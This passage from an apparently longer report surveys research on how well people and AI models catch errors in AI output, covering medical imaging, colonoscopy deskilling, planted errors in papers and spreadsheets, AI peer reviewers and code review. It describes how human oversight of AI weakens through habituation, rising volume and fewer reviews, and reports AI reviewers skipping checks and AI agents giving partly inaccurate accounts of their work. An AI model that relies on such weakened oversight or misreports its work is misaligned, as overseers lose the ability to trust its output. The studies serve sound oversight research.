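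An explanation also cannot help when the AI overlooks something, because there is no finding to explain. Sánchez reviews a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result resembles the errors of omission that Skitka's team found among students monitoring gauges.

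### Does using AI erode the skill of detection?

The mammogram readers were using AI when they missed those cancers. Another worry is that people who are used to AI will detect less even when they work without it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the video can raise this rate. In one randomized trial of 685 patients, it was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without.

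In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers began using AI with those done in the three months after, when the endoscopists used it for some patients but not others. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

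The main objection is that nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods, or to examination with or without AI. The patients, the season or how the work was organized may have changed. For example, if doctors reserved the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer adenomas in the other patients even if their skill had not declined.

Only a large change in the patients could explain the whole fall. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. The share of high-risk patients would then have to drop from 42% to 12% to bring the overall detection rate down from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall also persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Several smaller changes together could still explain part of it.

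In a later trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics in Norway before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). They recorded 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimeters or more. This measure includes some growths that are not adenomas, but it doesn't require a laboratory test.

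| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
| 6 experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's detection rate after losing it differed significantly from its rate at the start. The way the final examinations were divided among the inexperienced endoscopists could explain any improvement the group seems to have kept. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the final phase, and those who did the most had found many polyps from the beginning. If each endoscopist had kept their original rate, the group's final rate would still have been about 36%.

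The Norwegian results don't refute the Polish ones, because the two studies measured performance at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be real but temporary. A temporary decline would point to a change in habit more than a loss of ability. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to searching less widely with AI could keep doing so in examinations without it, then lose the habit after they stop using AI altogether.

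The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on AI, because it did not improve their detection and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, which AI is particularly good at finding. If the Polish endoscopists had become worse at noticing these small polyps, the trial's figures would not have shown a similar decline in Norway.

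Two other studies found no sign of harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of observations by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced AI. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a decline caused by AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study compared only six people.

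A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months. The AI group would also do some randomly selected examinations without AI, both during those months and after they had stopped using it. Researchers could then distinguish a temporary habit from a lasting loss of skill, and the results wouldn't be biased by doctors choosing which patients to examine unaided.

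Endoscopists are unlikely to notice such a decline in their own work. At the Polish rates, one who did 100 unassisted examinations before and 100 after would find adenomas in about 28 of the first 100 and 22 of the second. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, a hospital would need to pool about 820 unassisted examinations from each period. It can do that only if its endoscopists still do some examinations without AI.

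## Planted errors: what readers miss in finished documents

A finished report doesn't change while someone checks it, unlike the situations that nurses, plant operators and ships' officers monitor. The reader has no trend or alarm to help find an error, and a wrong number looks just like a right one. But the reader can go back and look again, which a nurse can't do with a tremor that has passed.

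Suppose a report puts a company's annual sales at $4.2 million in the summary and $2.4 million in a table. A reader who remembers the first figure may notice the conflict. If the report gives $4.2 million in both places and the company's accounts give $2.4 million, nothing in the report looks wrong. A reader will catch the mistake only by checking the accounts or already knowing roughly how much the company sells. A false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one, and language models write fluently even when they get the facts wrong.

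Documents do suit experiments, because researchers can plant errors in them and count how many the readers report.

### What journal reviewers report

Journals usually ask other researchers to review a study before publishing it. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analyzed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The experimenters put nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten overall.

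The error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

Some of the reviewers received training between the first paper and the later ones, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports. The results varied so much between trials that a modest benefit remains possible.

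Reviewers may notice more errors than they report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an earlier BMJ test with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. But that doesn't excuse the reviewers who let a paper through, who found fewer errors in the 2008 analysis than those who rejected it.

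### Spreadsheets, and what a second reader adds

People do better with spreadsheets, where a formula is either right or wrong. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. For comparison, proofreaders catch about 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones.

Detection rates vary widely from one error to another. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest ones. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14. In a study by Galletta and others, experience made inspectors faster but did not help them find more errors.

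Panko thinks people overestimate how well they check because they see the errors they fix and never learn how many remain. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, people checking their work lack the feedback that would let them learn from practice.

Missed errors matter more when one calculation feeds into another. In laboratory studies, people building spreadsheets get about 3.9% of cells wrong. If a total depends on 25 such cells and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one cell is wrong is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or about 63%. An inspector who fixes 60% of the errors lowers that chance only to about one in three.

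An obvious remedy is to have several people check. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes an experiment by Panko in which students inspected a spreadsheet alone, then met in teams of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and teams 83%. According to *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), the gain came entirely from pooling the errors members had already found alone, not from discussion.

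If each student had an independent 63% chance of catching each error, three together would catch 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. They fell short because some errors are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose each person has a 96% chance of catching an easy error and a 30% chance of catching a hard one, and the spreadsheet has equal numbers of both. One person will catch 63% on average, but three will catch nearly all the easy errors and only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall. A second reader is therefore more likely to catch an error that the first missed by chance than one that both lack the knowledge to see.

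### When errors are rare

The BMJ papers had nine major errors each, but many documents in ordinary work have none, and readers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for particular objects missed a larger share of the objects when these were rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who almost always find nothing learn to stop looking sooner.

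The experiments used images, and it is much less certain that the effect extends to text. Someone searching an image knows roughly what the target looks like, whereas a reader may not know what kind of error to expect. The BMJ trial can't show whether it does, because every paper had the same number of planted errors. A researcher would need to vary how often documents contain an error and see whether readers miss a larger share when errors are rare.

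Even if the effect holds for documents, fewer defects may get through when defects become rarer. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 documents, each with at most one defect.

| | Defects in 10% of documents | Defects in 1% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 100 | 10 |
| Share missed | 10% | 30% |
| Caught | 90 | 7 |
| Undetected | 10 | 3 |

Readers are three times as likely to miss each defect, but the number they miss falls from 10 to 3. If defects fell only to 5% and readers missed 30% of them, the number missed would instead rise to 15. The count also doesn't reflect how serious the defects are, and three bad ones could do more damage than ten trivial ones.

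The work becomes less rewarding for the checker, who used to catch a defect in about one document in 11 and now catches one in about 143.

### AI reviewers and 100 planted errors

Authors and journals have begun to use language models to review papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested several by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found his first, basic errors too easily, so he made subtler ones by altering some passages and deleting others. Between March and June 2026 he gave the papers to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and to two commercial reviewing services.

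The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. No human reviewers read the same papers, so the scores don't show whether the systems are better than people. Litvak used a language model to decide whether a comment matched a planted error, and he checked only a few of its decisions.

Running the same model three times did not reveal more errors, but combining different systems did, catching 93 of the 100. Litvak takes this as evidence that the models miss different things. This is partly true, but if the 11 systems he lists had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any particular one would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Some errors were hard for every reader, as with the students and their spreadsheets.

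A panel of human reviewers may raise a wider range of issues than a panel of AI reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and three AI models. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could be more useful than adding a second or third AI reviewer.

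### The errors nobody found were omissions

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. He had removed from one paper the authors' statements about preregistration (recording a research plan in advance) and their assurance that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and published the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements.

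A reader must expect a statement in order to notice that it is missing, just as the cruiser's commander expected a warning from other ships and noticed that none had come. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models had to identify what had been deleted from a document. They did badly even when given both the original and the edited version.

People also struggle with omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. Panko describes an experiment in which participants had to work out the cost of building a wall with a crew of two working three eight-hour days. Many left out the crew size, the number of days or the number of hours. The wall takes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labor. A person who forgets the crew size gets 24, and both the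 formula and the answer look plausible in the finished spreadsheet.

A checklist can help readers notice omissions by listing what a document should contain. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a trial of COBPeer, an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of items to include in reports of randomized trials. Early-career researchers who had training and used the tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. The study does not separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. A checklist also covers only the omissions that its designers thought of.

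### How many of the warnings are false?

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, but nobody checked whether its other comments were correct. The 11 listed systems made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. An editor who pooled their output to catch 93 errors would have to sort through all these comments and would probably start to discount them, as operators do with alarms that go off too often.

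In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI systems both altered and unaltered copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Together, the altered copies contained 357 planted errors, from subtle to blatant, in mathematics, numerical results, citations and general consistency. An AI panel, using software to check calculations, judged the systems' criticisms of the unaltered copies.

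In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on published AI research papers. They examined 316 of the mistakes it reported, in 60 papers, and confirmed 263. In a separate test, they planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

| Test | Best system's detection rate | Share of its warnings judged false |
|---|---|---|
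| Litvak, psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | 13% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI research | 60% | 17% |

These shares of false warnings would be higher if real errors were rarer, as with any alarm. In the 60 papers that Bianchi's group examined, the checker raised about 4.4 correct warnings and 0.9 false ones per paper. If papers had a tenth as many errors and the number of false warnings stayed the same, only about a third of the warnings would be right.

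The judgments are also uncertain. Bianchi's group assessed errors that the checker had already argued for, and plausible arguments may have persuaded them too easily. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, a person checked only the AI panel's decisions about planted errors, and only for one paper. Zubeldia's group also built Skepthical, the system that did best on astrophysics. Warnings about mathematics were the least reliable. The panel judged 30% of those from the leading systems false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

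Kim's group had scientists judge whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. The scientists noted that AI reviewers lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor issues.

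None of these tests shows how often AI reviewers miss the errors authors actually make. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories, although some kinds are surely more common than others. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because these are hard to score. The tools may therefore do worst on important problems that nobody has yet counted.

### What makes a reviewer look

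AI reviewers don't always use the tools they have for checking a paper. In the astrophysics test, Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sandbox where it could run calculations and fetch other papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it only read the paper and replied, catching 29% of the errors. Given detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and caught 61%. It still never fetched a cited paper, and it found only 27% of the citation errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers.

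Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, studied how an AI reviewer's effort depends on what it believes about the draft. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and some drafts contained one wrong figure. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each error that reached the client as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error.

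The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely when Lijo gave it the true error rate. At 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% and above, it checked all nine figures every time. It rarely checked just a few figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. When he stated the error rate correctly, no error got through. When he stated it as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 errors reached the client. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but then checked nothing, and seven errors got through.

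Whenever the reviewer looked up a figure that exposed an error, it corrected the error. It missed errors only when it did not look up the relevant figure. The experiment tested one model with explicit costs, so it is not direct evidence about people. It was not designed to measure false alarms, although the reviewer changed no figures in a separate set of 20 error-free drafts.

### Why better AI can leave as many errors undetected

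Lijo also offers a mathematical model of a checker who weighs the time spent looking against the cost of a missed error. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time needed to find one. Repairing a defect takes *r* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. If a share *q* of drafts is defective, the checker minimizes the expected total by looking for

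*k* ln(*q*/*q*\*) minutes, where *q*\* = *k*/(*c* − *r*).

If *q* is below *q*\*, the checker should not look. Otherwise they should keep looking until the chance that an undiscovered defect remains falls to about *q*\*, when another minute is no longer worth it. Lijo's example uses *k* = 5, *r* = 10 and *c* = 600, which makes *q*\* about 0.85%. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts.

| | 10% defective | 1% defective |
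|---|---|---|
| Checking time per draft | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Defects | 100 | 10 |
| Undetected | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Share missed | 8.5% | 85% |

The AI has become ten times as reliable, but the same number of defects get through, so the only benefit is saved time. This checker now misses ten times as large a share of the defects, without being bored or careless. A higher miss rate when errors are rare therefore doesn't by itself prove that a person's attention has failed.

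The model assumes one defect per draft, no false alarms and a checker who bears the consequences of missed errors. Employees, such as Dell'Acqua's recruiters, usually don't bear those consequences. As AI becomes more reliable, it costs employers more to motivate people to inspect its work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", according to Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

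Suppose an employer pays a checker a fee for every AI-written document that turns out to be correct, and careful checking takes $1 worth of effort per document and always works. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a checker who checks nothing still earns the fee for 90% of documents. Checking raises the chance of payment by 10 percentage points, so the fee must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the fee must be at least $100, and the employer has to pay it for nearly every document.

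The employer could pay for each error found instead, but that would reward people for reporting errors that don't exist. Or it could plant errors. If the AI is wrong in 1% of documents and the employer secretly adds an error to another 9%, the necessary fee drops back to $10. Checkers would also meet errors often enough to counter a prevalence effect, if there is one in text. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's own mistakes, or people would learn to look only for the planted ones. The employer would also have to remove any the checkers missed.

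Making the check easier may be better than paying more for it. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that anything that speeds up inspection will improve results. In Lijo's model, if 10% of drafts were defective and a link from each figure to its source halved the average time needed to find a defect, the checker would spend about 8 minutes on each draft instead of 12, and about 4 defects in 1,000 drafts would get through instead of 8.5.

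Checking may eventually stop being worthwhile, but an employer has to check many drafts to find out. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone must examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. In Lijo's experiment, the AI that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which is enough to put its error rate below about 2.1%. Given the costs Lijo had set, the client could have skipped the review.

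## Reviewing code written by AI

Most software teams have a second person read and approve a code change before merging it into the product's shared code. The reviewer sees the author's short description of the change, the lines removed and added, and usually whether the project's automated tests passed. Code is a finished document, like the papers and spreadsheets in the planted-error experiments, but a reviewer can also run it.

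The changed lines show only the result of the author's work. Suppose a colleague makes an online shop wait 30 seconds for the payment service instead of five. In her description, she explains that she first tried resending the request after five seconds, but some customers paid twice. She adds that she isn't sure 30 seconds is long enough during the holidays. The reviewer now knows the reason for the change, the option she rejected and the part she doubts. If an AI agent makes the same change, the reviewer may see only that 5 became 30 and a fluent description with no sign of doubt.

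An AI agent may also have made false starts that the project's history usually omits. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined the complete record of how Claude wrote a 21,000-line program over 25 sessions, following 678 instructions from a user. Claude's tests later caught an error in 14.3% of the cases in which it generated code. Claude fixed these errors before saving its work to the project's history, so a reviewer of the finished change would not have known which parts had gone wrong at first.

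The reviewer can ask the AI for its reasons, but the answer may be wrong. Leith checked Claude's statements to the user against the code and other records. They were 94.3% accurate when Claude reported or verified a fact, 91.1% when it explained how existing code worked, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem and 79.4% when it proposed a fix to the design. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each statement has a 93% chance of being right and the errors are independent, three statements have only about an 80% chance of all being right. Leith found at least one inaccuracy in roughly one of every four or five responses. The figures come from a single project, and Leith relied on language models for much of the checking.

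Often a person submits the AI's change but may not understand it much better than the reviewer does. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Perry and others in which people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. A reviewer who took their confidence as a sign that the code was secure would have been misled.

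### What reviewers want before they approve

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. They asked each person matching questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. The table also includes a result from the same survey that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports separately.

| Reviewers who reported | Human-authored changes | AI-authored changes |
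|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approving mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocking a change if they could not resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pausing a review because nobody clearly owned the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Being likely to accept a refactoring that passed its tests, without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

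Refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what the program does, produced the largest gap among the eight kinds of change in the survey, ahead of documentation and security. One reason may be that the author is claiming the program's behavior hasn't changed. Tests check only the behavior that someone thought to test, so a reviewer who doubts the claim has to look for side effects. When the author is a colleague, the reviewer can rely partly on knowing how carefully that person works.

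Many respondents missed being able to tell why the author had made a change. One wrote that with a human submission, "it is easy to infer the thought process". Among those who described how their communication had changed, 37.9% mentioned having to reconstruct the intent or context of AI-authored changes. About 65% of reviewers said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored change if its description was vague or generic.

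These answers describe what reviewers believe they do. The researchers invited developers whose addresses they found in public projects and also advertised on LinkedIn, so people with strong opinions about AI code may have been more likely to respond. The AI version of the question about accepting changes without explanation always came second and referred specifically to *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat those differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

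Reviewers' behavior may change less than their opinions when they think AI wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the same sections to other participants without the label. Participants looked at labeled code longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change.

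The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. In their review, 14 participants used the prompt, some as a requirement to check the code against. A prompt can partly explain why the code was written as it was, but it doesn't show which options the AI rejected.

### Twice as many changes

AI can increase the number of code changes faster than a company can find people to review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company was labeling about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

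| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Suppose reviewers used to spend 15 minutes on each change. If each developer still spent the same number of hours reviewing, and people reviewed the same share of changes, reviewers would now have about seven minutes for each change. The median change also became longer, so the time per line would fall from about 26 seconds to seven.

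The company avoided some of this by having people review a smaller share of the changes. With 68% coverage instead of 89%, the same hours would allow about nine minutes per review, but nearly a third of changes would get no human review. These times are illustrative, because He and colleagues measured how long changes waited for approval, not how long anyone spent reading them. They did find that reviewers commented on a smaller share of the changes they reviewed. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

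The decline in scrutiny affected reviewing as a whole, and reviewers did not single out AI-authored changes for less attention. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), nobody else reviewed or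 commented on 79.0% of the merged changes that a person made with AI. Some of these projects may have had no one else available to review changes.

Reviewers may also become less demanding as they get used to AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell and the median size of the agents' changes stayed flat, so neither a general drop in standards nor smaller changes would explain the result.

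The paper interprets this as habituation, which would fit the gauge experiment in which people watched a consistently reliable computer less closely. But reviewers may have learned which changes they could safely approve, or how to assign tasks that agents do well. An approval rate can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show how many of the approved changes had bugs.

### What a flat revert rate can mean

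At He's company, the share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier merged changes, fell slightly. It might have risen if reviewers were letting more bugs through. The share of submitted changes that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the revert rate depends on detection as well as on quality. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes have serious bugs, and developers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 buggy changes remain. If the number of buggy changes doubles to 80 but developers find and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but 60 remain. The AI-authored code may well have been sound, but the revert rate alone cannot establish that.

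Having fewer people read the code could itself mean that fewer bugs are found. A bug may also stay hidden because the faulty code rarely runs, as happened with one company's weekly backups. In total, He's company was also producing 3.1 times as many changes, so if the rates of bugs and detection stayed the same, the number of undiscovered bugs entering the code each month would have roughly tripled.

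The data on bug fixes are mixed. He and colleagues estimate that developers' bug fixes increased 2.6-fold with AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. That comparison would miss bugs that took longer to appear or that somebody else fixed. To separate sound work from undetected bugs, the company could ask experienced reviewers to examine a random sample of merged changes in depth, including ones nobody had complained about.

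### Bugs that only a rule reveals

Extra review time helps only if the reviewer can recognize the bug. Zietsman (2026) reported three small experiments in which AI models reviewed short functions, each with one planted bug. Every experiment used five functions, and each model reviewed each function five times without being told what the code was supposed to do.

The five bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong for century years. Claude caught all of them every time. In the second experiment, each function broke a convention of a particular field, such as insurance or tax. Claude caught three of these bugs every time and a fourth in four out of five reviews, but it never caught the fifth.

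That bug was in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known rates. The code used a straight line, but the bond market's convention is log-linear, which uses the logarithms of the values. Halfway between 2% and 8%, a straight line gives 5% and a log-linear estimate gives 4%. Both answers look reasonable, and the straight-line code was correctly written. In all five reviews, Claude raised a different concern, about the order of the data, and declared the function correct.

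The third experiment used new functions and four AI reviewers. The table gives the number of reviews, out of five, in which each reviewer caught the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes in medical records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
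| Check digit in ships' identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function required a 45-minute reserve for jets and a 30-minute reserve for piston aircraft, which reverses the international rule. Claude stated the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five reviews. No reviewer caught the medical bug, which allowed a code for the cause of an injury to appear as the main diagnosis. If a patient breaks a wrist in a fall, for example, the main diagnosis has to be the broken wrist, not the fall.

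These reviewers were AI models, so the results don't show how often people miss such bugs. But the code would also look fine to a person who doesn't know the fuel rule. Similarly, a premature baby's sucking movements could alarm only someone who knew what was normal at that age. A human reviewer may at least realize that the figures need checking and ask a pilot.

The experiment used too few functions for its scores to estimate how well these models review ordinary code. Newer models may also be able to check code against more published rules. They can't check it against a rule that exists only in a company's internal documents unless someone supplies the rule, and Zietsman points out that a public experiment can't test that case.

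An accident in the second experiment showed how much a stated rule helps. At first, the description at the top of each function included the convention the function was supposed to follow, so Claude could compare the code with the description. Zietsman noticed this and replaced the descriptions with neutral ones before rerunning the test.

### How many bugs do people catch?

Most of the closest experiments with people did not measure the share of bugs they caught. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files they showed practitioners, but they were studying attention and did not score how many faults each person found. Panko's average detection rate of 60% for spreadsheet errors is a rough comparison at best, because code reviewers face different errors and can have different aids.

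In a 2026 experiment by Singh and others, which Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied how complex the code was and whether they labeled the revision as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds at work, asking for smaller and simpler changes may protect a project better than labeling AI code. At He's company, however, the median change was getting longer.

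In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with buggy AI code. Some bugs were the AI's own, and the researchers injected others by making small changes, such as altering an operator or number. The students succeeded in 89.57% of 2,636 sessions. This success rate doesn't measure how often they detected bugs, because a student might solve a problem by rewriting the code without identifying what was wrong with it.

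Comments in AI-generated code can make people more willing to use it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers received AI-generated solutions to a problem, with or without AI-written comments. Those who saw the comments submitted solutions more like the AI's, whatever their expertise. The study measured only similarity, so it doesn't show whether the comments helped people understand good code or made them less critical of bad code. A comment stating the wrong fuel rule would make the faulty fuel function look more convincing.

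Some review tools give the reviewer more to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. Reviews took longer when the tool showed its suggestions to reviewers, who felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. The team then collapsed the suggestions so reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

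### Tests, specifications and AI reviewers

Automated tests are the most established supplement to human review. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers can rerun tests after every change without the fatigue that comes with repeated human review.

Claude's tests in Leith's project caught enough errors to show that an AI can find many of its own mistakes by testing its code. But the 14.3% figure counts only the errors that the tests exposed, so it doesn't show how many they missed. If the tests caught 80% of all errors, another 3.6% of the generated pieces of code would have had an error that got through. If they caught half, it would be another 14.3%.

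Tests are weakest when they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. If an AI wrongly assumes that jets need a 45-minute reserve, it may write a function that returns 45 and a test that expects 45. The test will pass, and a reviewer may take that as independent confirmation. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty failed for the same reason. Zietsman cites research from 2025 in which tests written by language models reflected the errors typical of those models and neglected the more varied mistakes that people make. One respondent in the survey by Rahman and colleagues used to glance over AI-written tests but had begun to examine them with "maximum scrutiny".

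A written specification can supply the missing rule. Zietsman tested executable specifications, which state the required behavior in structured sentences that a computer can run as tests. A specification for the fuel function might read, "Given a jet aircraft, when the program calculates the final reserve, then the result is enough fuel for 30 minutes." The faulty code would fail this test immediately, even if no reviewer knew the rule.

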